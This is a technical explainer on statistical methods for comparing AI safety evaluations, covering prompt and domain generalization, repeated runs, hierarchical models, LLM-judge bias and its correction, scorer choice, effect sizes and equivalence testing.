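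A claim about kinds of harm that the benchmark left out goes beyond even generalized accuracy. An evaluator who supports such a claim with standard errors based only on prompts commits what the psychologist Herbert Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies the idea to claims about GPT-4, retells a thought experiment that Clark borrowed. Two experimenters each pick a few nouns and verbs at random and test participants on them. One finds that nouns score significantly higher than verbs, and the other finds the reverse. Both results can be sound for the words tested, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general, because each experimenter used only a few words and testing more people doesn't add any.

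Treating the domains as fixed better suits the design of the 20-model study. Contreras based the ten policies on research, developers' usage policies and regulations, and does not present them as a complete list of harms. A company that cares about exactly those ten policies can use the 12-point threshold. The 21-point threshold is for broader claims about safety. Because the ten domains were not a random sample, it relies on a judgment that other domains would resemble them.

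Aymara's software wrote the prompts from the policy texts, with extra examples in three domains and instructions to make the prompts more challenging in one of them, so they were not a random sample either. Strictly speaking, the results generalize only to other prompts the same software would write, which may differ from what users type.

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) measured how much a ranking depends on the choice of prompts. The study ranked eight open models by how consistently they inferred a prompt's structure across repeated calls. It resampled whole prompts, keeping all the models' results on each prompt together. The bottom two models kept their ranks in 99% and 86% of the resamples, the top two in 68% each, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. As with the 20 safety composites, the worst system could be identified much more reliably than the best.

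### Repeated runs and false replication

Counting repeated runs of the same prompt as independent observations is called pseudoreplication, or false replication. This error is why copying every score ten times in the earlier ANOVA example made a nonsignificant difference highly significant. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) makes the same point about pass/fail scores, where identical reruns can push the p-value arbitrarily close to zero.

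Real runs are rarely identical, but many are similar. In an experiment from the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B answered the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro ten times with some randomness in its output. It got the same result all ten times on 5,604 of them, nearly half. Counting repeated runs as separate observations is a bigger problem for small benchmarks, because evaluators repeat them most. In the fall of 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran MMLU-Pro only once but ran a set of 30 mathematics problems ten times, which produced 300 responses to the same 30 problems.

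*Mind the GAP*, discussed earlier, shows how much this can affect a safety study. It kept 13 of its 16 significant results when it used only one run per configuration. The study measured whether models attempted forbidden actions with software tools. Its 42 jailbreak scenarios, each in two wordings, make 84 configurations, and three runs of each make about 252 responses per model and system prompt. If runs of the same configuration had a correlation of 0.8, those 252 responses would provide only as much information as about 97 independent ones.

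The three comparisons that lost significance had the smallest effects of the 16. *Mind the GAP* reports that the other 13 remained significant across 100 random selections of runs. All six models still behaved significantly more safely with a safety-focused system prompt than with a neutral one.

The three results lost in the drop from 16 to 13 could still be true. Discarding two thirds of the responses loses information, because three runs measure a system's behavior on a scenario better than one. But 84 observations may still be too many, since each scenario appears in two wordings.

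*When LLMs get significantly worse* recommends averaging the runs for each prompt before testing, which avoids both problems. Each system then has one score per prompt, and the evaluator can compare these scores with a paired t test or, for small benchmarks, a permutation test. The permutation test randomly swaps the two systems' scores within each prompt many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one.

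Extra runs are still useful, up to a point. With n prompts and R runs of each, the variance of a system's mean score is:

Var(mean) = σ²(prompts)/n + σ²(runs)/(nR)

The first variance measures how much the system's expected score differs between prompts, and the second measures how much its score varies between runs of the same prompt. Adding runs shrinks only the second term. For benchmark accuracy, the prompts are fixed, so the first term disappears and enough runs can make the estimate as precise as the evaluator wants.

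Benchmarks with the same average score can differ in how much of the variation is between questions and how much is between attempts at the same question. In NIST's data, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. Scores on the word problems varied more between questions and less between attempts at the same question than scores on the logical fallacies task.

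When planning an evaluation, developers gain less from repeating each prompt if more of the variance lies between prompts. In a hypothetical evaluation with a pass rate of 83%, a single response has a variance of 0.141, so 100 prompts with one run each give a standard error of 3.8 points. Ten runs per prompt lower the standard error to only 3.5 points if differences between prompts account for 0.12 of the 0.141, but to 2.2 points if they account for 0.04.

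Adding prompts or runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty from choices that stay fixed throughout an evaluation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists temperature, the choice of model and the scoring method among these choices. Evaluators can measure their effect only by repeating the evaluation with different choices, and should otherwise report them alongside the result as a source of sensitivity. Contreras used each model's default settings with one exception, so the study can't show whether the ranking would change under other settings.

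A run is the right unit when the claim is about one system's behavior on one prompt, such as how often it gives instructions for a particular weapon in response to one exact wording of the request. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, accepts that fresh responses to the same prompt may be independent draws from a model's possible outputs. They still aren't equivalent to answers from different people, and counting them that way makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises basing sample sizes on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of responses.

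### Hierarchical models for small evaluations

A hierarchical model can represent runs, prompts and domains together, so the evaluator doesn't have to reduce the data to one level. For pass/fail responses like those in the 20-model study, a suitable model would be:

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + τᵢ + βd + γᵢd + δⱼ

This adds two terms to the earlier logistic mixed model: βd, the effect of domain d, and γᵢd, how much better or worse system i does in that domain than expected from its overall record. The comparison between systems applies to new domains if γ is random, but only to the domains tested if it is fixed.

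Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed *HiBayES*, a framework and software for models of this kind, at the UK AI Security Institute. It is Bayesian, so the evaluator first specifies which values are plausible in a prior distribution, and the model then updates that distribution using the data. They recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are becoming more common because one difficult task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

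The main benefit for small samples is partial pooling, which moves each domain's estimate toward the system's average, and moves it further when the domain has fewer prompts. In a simplified version, the weight on the domain's own score is:

weight = variance between domains / (variance between domains + sampling variance of the domain's score)

Suppose a system passes all 20 prompts in one domain but averages 80% overall, and its true pass rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across domains. The variance between domains is 0.01 and the sampling variance is about 0.16/20, or 0.008, so the domain's own score gets a weight of 0.56 and its estimated pass rate is about 91% rather than 100%. If the system had passed all of 200 prompts, the estimate would be about 99%.

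One of the team's examples shows the difference between generalizing to new questions and generalizing to new domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives an average of 78% with a standard error of half a percentage point, but that average mostly reflects the larger number of reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval that covered both.

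That wide interval represents the uncertainty better, but two domains provide little information about how much domains vary in general, so the result depends heavily on the prior. The team's prior for the spread between domains was about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, while coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8. An evaluator with so few domains should refit the model with a much wider prior and report how much the interval changes.

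Non-Bayesian mixed models also have difficulty with sparse data. When Mandujano Reyes fitted one to weakly clustered pass/fail scores, the software estimated the variance between clusters as exactly zero, which reduced the model to an ordinary regression. An evaluator should check the estimated variances before trusting the standard errors, because a zero may only mean that the data were too sparse to measure the clustering.

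Luettgau and colleagues argue that averaging runs before a test discards variation and leads to overconfidence. This criticism is fair when an evaluator averages across prompts or domains and then generalizes to new ones, but it doesn't apply to averaging equal numbers of runs within each prompt. The variation among those prompt averages already includes the run-to-run noise that remains after averaging, so the standard error for new prompts is correct. A hierarchical model is more useful when some prompts have many more runs than others, or when the evaluator wants to know how much of the variation comes from domains, prompts and runs.

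The structure of the statistical model matters as much as the prior. The team collected 11,650 attempts by four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Most tasks had a success rate near 0 or 1, so repeated attempts added little. A statistical model that allowed extra variation in the success rate fitted these results better than a standard binomial model, and the team recommends that kind for agent evaluations.

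The framework doesn't fully replace corrections for multiple comparisons. Luettgau and colleagues argue that no adjustment is necessary because one model estimates everything together. Partial pooling pulls extreme estimates toward the average, which makes false differences less likely, but it doesn't hold the family-wise error rate at a fixed level such as 5%. They declare a difference only when two systems' 95% intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than an ordinary test of one pair. If the estimates are independent and equally precise, this rule requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, while Tukey's test for all pairs of 20 systems would require about 3.5.

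## Errors in the scoring that the tests do not see

In most safety evaluations an LLM judge produces the scores, and it makes mistakes. Some are random, raising one response's score and lowering another's, and these largely average out over many prompts. Others are systematic, meaning the judge consistently scores one system too high or another too low. Adding prompts doesn't remove these errors, because if every score for a system is two points too high, its average will also be two points too high, even over 100,000 prompts.

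Tukey's test and the Bonferroni correction guard only against random error. The tests compare the gap between two systems with the scatter of their scores, and a constant bias toward one system can widen the gap without adding to the scatter. Blocking by prompt removes judging errors that affect all systems equally on a given prompt, but not errors that depend on which system answered. Averaging over domains doesn't help either if the judge favors the same system in all of them.

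### A false difference that survives correction

Suppose two systems each answer 80% of prompts safely. The judge recognizes every safe answer, but it passes 9% of the first system's unsafe answers and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second system words them more politely. Their expected scores are:

- First system: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.09 = 81.8%
- Second system: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 83.0%

The second system looks 1.2 points safer, although the two are equally safe. The table compares this false gap with its standard error when the systems' scores are independent.

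| Prompts per system | Standard error of the gap, in points | False gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.70 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 40,000 | 0.27 | 4.5 |

With 20 systems and 190 pairs, Tukey's threshold is about 3.5 standard errors and Bonferroni's about 3.7, so at 40,000 prompts the false gap caused by the judge's bias exceeds both thresholds. Few safety benchmarks are that large, but a paired test would need only half as many prompts if the two systems' scores correlated at 0.5 across shared prompts. Increasing a test's power to detect real differences also makes it more likely to detect the judge's bias.

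Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula behind this example. If a system is truly safe on a share s of prompts, and the judge passes a share a of its safe answers and a share b of its unsafe ones, then:

expected score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

When a and b are the same for two systems, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (a − b). A judge with the same error rates for every system therefore shrinks real differences but can't create one between equally safe systems. A judge whose error rates differ between systems can create a false one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its judge passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, and cautions that such errors may vary across systems and not cancel in comparisons.

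Wrongly flagged safe answers deserve as much attention as missed unsafe ones, because a fairly safe system produces many more safe answers. If 80% of each system's answers were safe, and the judge wrongly flagged 2% of one system's safe answers and 5% of the other's, the false gap would be 0.80 × 3, or 2.4 points. This is twice the gap in the example, even though the difference in error rates is half as large.

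Real judges' accuracy can differ enough between systems to reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two LLM judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. For one judge, a − b was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The judges were scoring correctness rather than safety, but the formula applies to both.

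### How often biased judges produce false positives

Arawjo simulated this problem to test evalstats, a software package for analyzing small AI evaluations. The simulations covered 2,046 scenarios per statistical test, with 200 datasets per scenario. The groups always had equal true scores. The simulated judge added random noise and, in some scenarios, a bias of 0.07 or 0.30 standard deviations.

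A second check used real LLM judges on texts that people had already scored, including chatbot answers, translations and app reviews. It compared groups made up of the same texts, with a different judge scoring each group. The table gives the average false-positive rates at the 5% threshold, with and without a correction based on human labels.

| Test | Simulated judges, raw scores | Simulated judges, corrected | Real judges, raw scores | Real judges, corrected |
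|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ANOVA | 15.4% | 5.3% | 89.6% | 5.6% |
| Blocked ANOVA | 15.7% | 4.8% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| Kruskal-Wallis | 15.6% | 5.2% | 88.7% | 5.6% |
| Friedman | 17.2% | 5.1% | 96.5% | 5.0% |

The figures near 90% mostly show what happens when an evaluator compares scores from different judges, a check that Arawjo made deliberately adversarial. They are not estimates for a typical evaluation, which uses the same judge for every system. The 15% figures are closer to ordinary practice, but they depend on the mix of scenarios. They include judges with no bias, so the rate for biased judges is higher.

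Switching to a rank-based test made no difference. A biased judge shifts the ranks along with the scores.

### Why high agreement with humans is not enough

Evaluators usually defend a judge by reporting how well it agrees with people on a sample of responses. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. The risk returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

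Random noise in a judge's scores lowers their agreement with human scores, but it also makes bias less likely to produce a significant result. Suppose a judge favors one of two equally safe systems by 0.3 standard deviations, and each system answers 100 prompts. If the judge's scores correlate with human scores at only 0.32 within each system, the noise inflates the standard error and a false positive occurs about 10% of the time. At a correlation of 0.71 the rate is 32%, and at 0.89 it is 47%. The rate rises because the bias stays the same while the noise shrinks.

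A bias that adds the same constant to every score does not change a correlation, so a correlation cannot reveal it. The bias lowers measures of absolute agreement, but only slightly when it is small compared with the spread of the scores.

Results were better for pass/fail scores. Agreement on these is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. A higher kappa lowered the risk of a false positive, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

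Arawjo also constructed a false finding from real data, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six LLM judges from different providers scored the same essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average agreed with the raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which counts as substantial agreement.

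A Kruskal-Wallis test on the judges' scores gave a p-value of 0.00019, and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after Holm's correction. Averaging the six judges' scores had not removed their bias, which came mainly from scoring one topic 0.15 points too high. Correcting the scores with the 120 human labels raised the p-value to 0.31. Arawjo picked these topics because the raters' scores were nearly equal, so the case shows that such errors can happen but not how often they do.

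### Correcting the scores with human labels

The correction in these examples is prediction-powered inference. People score a small random sample of the responses that the judge has also scored, and the evaluator uses the difference to adjust the judge's average. In its simplest form:

corrected score = judge's mean over all responses + mean of (human score − judge score) over the labeled responses

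In the example with two equally safe systems, the judge's scores are 1.8 points too high for the first system and 3.0 points too high for the second. Subtracting these amounts gives a score of 80% for both.

The method also adds the uncertainty of the correction to the standard error. With 40,000 prompts and 200 human labels per system, the standard error of the gap rises from 0.27 points to about 1.6, so a gap of 1.2 points is no longer evidence of a difference between the systems. The judge's scores still make the estimate much more precise, because the standard error would be 4 points with only the 200 human labels per system.

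In the version that Arawjo uses, a weight between 0 and 1 multiplies the judge's contribution. The weight is near 1 for an accurate judge and near 0 for a useless one, in which case the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. How much the judge helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones:

effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all responses))

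In the essay example, ρ² was 0.42, so 30 labels per topic gave about as much information as 47. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and thinks a judge below 0.2 is not worth using.

The package applies the correction only if there are at least 50 judge-scored items, and it reports nothing with fewer than 15 human labels per system. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30. Evaluators have to choose the responses for labeling at random, and when systems share prompts, people must label every system's response to the same prompts. Labeling only suspicious-looking responses invalidates the method. In the worst simulated scenario with nonrandom labeling, the corrected Friedman test gave false positives 59% of the time. Anyone who adjusts the judge's instructions after looking at the labeled sample needs a new sample, since the judge's errors on the old one will look smaller than they are.

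Thirty labels may be too few for safety scores, because unsafe responses are rare. In the same example, a random sample of 30 responses from the second system would contain no judge errors about 40% of the time, and the software would then treat the judge as perfect for that system. Arawjo acknowledges this problem and suggests adding two invented items per system to the labeled set, one safe response that the judge marked unsafe and one unsafe response that it marked safe, and disclosing them. The problem is worse for a system that gives unsafe responses 1% of the time, because 30 random responses would include no unsafe ones about 74% of the time.

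Some evaluators may prefer to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system. Lee and colleagues correct scores by solving their formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured score − b) / (a − b)

The correction for judge errors has been shown to stay unbiased when the tested responses differ from the calibration set, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly correct. That condition fails exactly when judge bias creates a false difference between systems. Applying a pooled b of 12% to the two equally safe systems would widen the false gap from 1.2 points to about 1.4. On Fiedler's biology questions, a shared correction moved one judge's estimate further in the wrong direction, from 12.7 points to 33.0.

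With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave confidence intervals too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, which also used separate labels for each model, got the direction of the gap right. But its estimates were about three times the true gap, and three of its four confidence intervals did not contain the true gap. Fiedler recommends reporting a − b for each model and the difference between models. When a − b is close to zero, replacing the judge is probably better than looking for a better correction.

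### The judge in the 20-model study

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* checked its judge against one person, who scored 226 of the 4,520 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample covered all 20 models and all ten domains evenly. The two agreed on 93% of responses, with a kappa of 0.85. The judge caught 91% of the 80 responses that the person considered unsafe and missed about seven. The published figures imply that it also flagged about nine, or 6%, of the 146 responses that the person considered safe.

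These are good results for an LLM judge, but they describe its average performance over all 20 models. The sample included only about 11 responses from each model, about four of them unsafe. If the judge missed 9% of a model's unsafe answers, a sample of four would contain no misses 69% of the time, and if it missed 15%, 52% of the time. The sample is therefore too small to show whether the judge misses a larger share of unsafe answers from some models than from others, and the study doesn't report error rates by model. Following Arawjo's advice would have taken 600 labels, 30 for each model.

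The validation also used only one rater, so it doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed. That rater scored no responses to the 24 dropped prompts, so the 93% figure doesn't cover the judge's hardest cases.

The largest difference in the study, between Claude Haiku 3.5 (86.2%) and Command R (52.4%), is too wide for judge error to explain. If both models were truly safe on 70% of prompts, the judge would have had to pass more than half of Claude Haiku 3.5's unsafe answers and flag a quarter of Command R's safe ones to produce those scores. Its overall rates for these two errors are 9% and 6%, respectively. Judge error could, however, explain gaps of a few points between neighbors in the ranking.

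Safety studies commonly validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with experts. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of temporal and linguistic weaknesses in models' safeguards, compared its judge with experts on 270 responses and found 86.7% agreement. It reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and interprets this as missing one violation in ten. But 9.6% is the 26 missed violations divided by all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The study's other figures imply that about 195 responses were unsafe, so the judge missed roughly 13% of violations. The study treats its attack success rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable for each rate alone, but the difference between two lower bounds can still be too large or too small.

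### Scores that depend on the protocol

Human labels can correct a judge that applies its rules badly, but they can't settle a disagreement about what the rules should be. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the choice of rules matters. They used five benchmarks that derive their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers, and split each into a set of prompts and a scorer (the judge model with its instructions, rubric and scale). They then tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded the same answer, so differences between scorers can't come from randomness in the models' responses.

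The next table shows the share of responses to one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions, that each scorer marked unsafe.

| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a usage policy | 29% |
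| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and they call the difference suggestive. They also can't tell how much of the scorer effect comes from the judge model and how much from the rubric.

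A strict scorer lowers every model's safety score but may not change the models' order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore ranked the models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it marked nearly everything unsafe. Gemma-2-9B was always among the three safest models, and two models that developers had modified to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. The rankings varied more in the middle, where one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places and two others moved across six.

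Agreement between benchmarks also varied by type of harm. The average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.84 for fraud, but 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, a model's rank on privacy correlated at 0.69 with its rank on other harms, so the choice of benchmark mattered more than the category of harm. Part of the disagreement may come from matching categories by name, since "privacy" can cover different things in different benchmarks. The prompts that most divided the scorers were often requests for explanation, such as how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers penalize any substantive explanation, while others penalize a response only if it gives actionable steps.

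A significant difference found under one scoring protocol is a difference in safety as that protocol defines it. Its p-value doesn't account for variation between scorers. Evaluators can check whether the result depends on the scorer with fairly little extra work, by keeping the responses and grading them again with several scorers. Pairs of systems that stay in the same order under every scorer support a broader claim than pairs whose order changes.

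The 20-model study used one judge to score responses. The models scored lowest on privacy and impersonation, a domain that overlaps with the category on which these five benchmarks agreed least. The study's policy treats impersonating a public figure as a violation, but the study acknowledges that developers may regard the same response as satire. A person applying that policy would also mark the response unsafe, so the judge's high agreement with its human rater doesn't show which view is right.

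## Statistical significance and practical superiority

A statistically significant difference between two systems may still be too small to matter. A difference matters in practice when it is large enough to change a decision, usually because one system would do noticeably less harm in use.

### How sample size sets the cutoff

Suppose an evaluator compares 20 systems whose scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 15 points. Tukey's HSD is then about 5.01 × 15/√n for n prompts. The table also gives the test's chance of detecting a true gap of five points or one point between two particular systems.

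| Prompts per system | HSD, in points | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap | Chance of detecting a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | over 99.9% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | over 99.9% | 88% |

A one-point gap means the same to users in every row, but it is almost never significant in the first row and nearly always significant in the last. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials. With that many trials, even an effect far too small to matter would have been significant, so the study tested whether its effects were small enough to ignore.

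The top row shows the opposite problem, because an evaluator with 100 prompts would miss a real five-point gap 88% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore a poor reason to call two systems equally safe. The 20-model study found no significant pair by its own test, although its best and worst systems were 34 points apart.

Small evaluations also overestimate the gaps they detect. With 100 prompts, a true gap of five points is significant only if chance raises the observed gap to at least 7.5, so every significant estimate of that gap is at least 50% too large.

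### Fifteen wins from one score

The 15 comparisons behind a claim that the leading system is "significantly better than 15 of 19 rivals" all use the same leader's score, so they are not 15 separate confirmations. If the leader happened to score two points too high, all 15 gaps are two points too wide.

Suppose every score has an independent error with variance σ². The gap between two scores then has a variance of 2σ². Averaging the leader's gaps over its 15 rivals cancels most of the error in the rivals' scores but none of the error in the leader's, so the average has a variance of σ² + σ²/15. The average of 15 independent gaps would have a variance of only 2σ²/15. The 15 comparisons therefore estimate the leader's average lead over these rivals slightly less precisely than two independent comparisons would.

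Prompts that happen to suit the leading system, or a judge that favors it, help it in all 15 comparisons. To confirm the lead, the evaluator would have to test the systems again on new prompts, preferably with a different judge.

Like a mean win rate, the number of wins depends on which systems are compared. Adding ten very unsafe systems would change a record of 15 wins out of 19 to 25 out of 29.

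### The leader's luck

The highest score tends to reflect good luck as well as good performance. Among 20 equally safe systems with independent errors, the top score is on average about 1.9 standard errors above its true value, and the bottom score is equally far below its own. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the top score is inflated by an average of 2.8 points with 100 prompts and 0.9 points with 1,000. If the systems' scores correlate at 0.5 across shared prompts, the inflation falls to about 1.3 standard errors, because shared errors raise or lower all the scores together.

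In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) call this inflation of the top score the winner's curse. They estimate it at 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks, none of them about safety. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests 173 models on 500 software tasks, two models tied for first at 79.2%, with an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

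To estimate the inflation in the top score, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew a random sample of about 270 of the 500 tasks and ranked the models again. Each time, they recorded how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on all 500. They then averaged these differences and scaled the result down to account for the larger size of the full benchmark. They drew fewer than 500 tasks because a full-sized bootstrap is unreliable when systems are nearly tied. They checked the correction by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. It reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

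The theory assumes groups of exactly equal systems, which the paper acknowledges is an idealization. When one system is far ahead of the rest, luck contributes little to its win, so its score is hardly inflated.

For equally good systems, the inflation is approximately δ/√n, where δ depends on the number of systems and how their scores vary together. For the 20 independent systems above, δ is 1.87 × 15, or about 28 points, so keeping the inflation below half a point would take (28/0.5)², or about 3,100 prompts.

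Tukey's test for a difference between the leader and another system accounts for the leader having been chosen by its score, but it doesn't correct that score or the size of the lead for this selection. The simplest remedy is to choose the leader on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

### Effect sizes a deployer can use

The raw difference is one system's mean score minus the other's. For pass/fail scores, it is the difference between their failure rates in percentage points. Cohen's d divides the raw difference by the standard deviation of individual scores, pooled across the two systems:

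d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / pooled standard deviation

The odds ratio here, which logistic regression also gives, is one system's odds of failure divided by the other's. The table shows all three measures for invented failure rates.

| Failure rates | Raw difference, in points | Cohen's d | Odds ratio | Extra failures per million risky requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 5 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 50,000 |
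| 10% and 5% | 5 | 0.19 | 2.1 | 50,000 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 1,000 |

A company deciding which system to deploy should start with the raw difference, because multiplying it by the number of risky requests gives the number of extra failures. The odds ratio alone does not give this number, since it is nearly the same in the bottom two rows, where the extra failures differ by a factor of 50. However, a company that knows its own system's failure rate can use the odds ratio to estimate a rival system's. If its current system fails on 0.1% of real requests and a benchmark gives the rival an odds ratio of 2, the rival would fail on about 0.2%, if the ratio carries over from the benchmark.

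Cohen's d is the least useful of the three for this decision because it depends on how much the scores vary and on which variation the evaluator measured. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning in language models, reports values of d above 30, although 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The values are so high because the denominator was the tiny variation among three runs of the same test, and the study warns against reading them as ordinary effect sizes. The *Alignment Leaderboard* displays effect sizes, labeled from "negligible" to "large", beside its significance tests. These labels help readers ignore tiny gaps, but they don't show how many more conversations would go badly.

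A raw five-point lead on a graded composite has a similar limitation, because it could mean that every response was slightly better or that one in 20 went from plainly harmful to entirely safe. The company needs to know the share of responses that fall below some unacceptable level, which it can't work out from the mean.

Medical researchers often convert a raw difference into the number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the difference. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) applied this to six models on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

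### Setting the smallest difference that matters

The smallest difference that matters, Δ, is the gap below which an evaluator will treat two systems as equally safe in practice. It can come from a limit on extra failures:

Δ = extra failures that would be tolerable / risky requests expected

If a company expects a million risky requests a year and could tolerate 1,000 extra failures, Δ is 0.1 points. A smaller company with 20,000 such requests and the same limit could use a Δ of 5 points. For severe harms, the limit should be much lower, perhaps a single failure.

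Published studies tend to define Δ on their scoring scale. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), on copyright infringement, used 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half a rubric category. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used 0.25 points on a five-point scale, which is stricter than the common rule of half a standard deviation (0.44 points in that study). Gringras set Δ at two percentage points before collecting the data. On a service that receives a million risky requests, two percentage points would mean 20,000 extra failures, so a margin that works for a benchmark study can be much too wide for deployment.

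A very small Δ may be impossible to test in practice. If two systems each fail 1% of the time, an evaluator would need about 170,000 independent prompts per system for an 80% chance of showing that their failure rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. Few evaluators could run that many. Those with fewer prompts can still report the largest difference consistent with their data, and the company can decide whether that many extra failures would be acceptable.

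### Better, equivalent or undecided

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the systems differ by at least Δ, and the evaluator needs evidence to reject it. The standard version, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks each direction separately. With an observed gap g and a standard error SE, a large evaluation shows equivalence at the 5% level when both of these hold:

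(g + Δ)/SE > 1.645 and (Δ − g)/SE > 1.645

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test uses a 5% significance level. The two tests need no correction for multiplicity, since the gap can't be above +Δ and below −Δ at once.

In the audio study, the 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229 points, just inside the margin of 0.25. The study concluded that its small model's ratings were equivalent to those of GPT-4o mini.

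If the same interval lies entirely above +Δ, it shows that one system is better by more than Δ. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) calls this practical superiority. If the interval crosses either margin, the result is undecided. The next table compares one planned pair of systems using a Δ of two points, again with independent scores and a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Observed lead | Prompts per system | 90% interval | Significant at 5%? | Verdict | Probability that the lead exceeds 2 points |
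|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1,000 | 2.9 to 5.1 | Yes | Better | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Yes | Equivalent | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | −0.6 to 1.6 | No | Equivalent | 1% |
| 2.5 | 1,000 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Yes | Undecided | 77% |
| 3.0 | 100 | −0.5 to 6.5 | No | Undecided | 68% |

A significant result can therefore receive any of the three verdicts. The leads in the second and fourth rows are both almost certainly real, but the one in the second row is too small to matter, and the one in the fourth may be smaller than two points.

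Gringras found that two of three scaffolds each lowered average safety by 0.8 points. With about 15,000 evaluations per configuration, both drops were statistically significant, but both were also practically equivalent to no change, within a margin of two points.

The last column of the table gives the Bayesian probabilities that the true gap lies inside, above or below the region of practical equivalence, which is the range from −Δ to +Δ. They assume a flat prior, which treats all gaps as equally plausible before seeing the data. Requiring 95% probability for a verdict gives the same results as the intervals. The probabilities are more informative when the result is undecided, because a company that can switch systems at no cost might reasonably act on a probability of 77%. With little data, the probabilities depend heavily on the prior.

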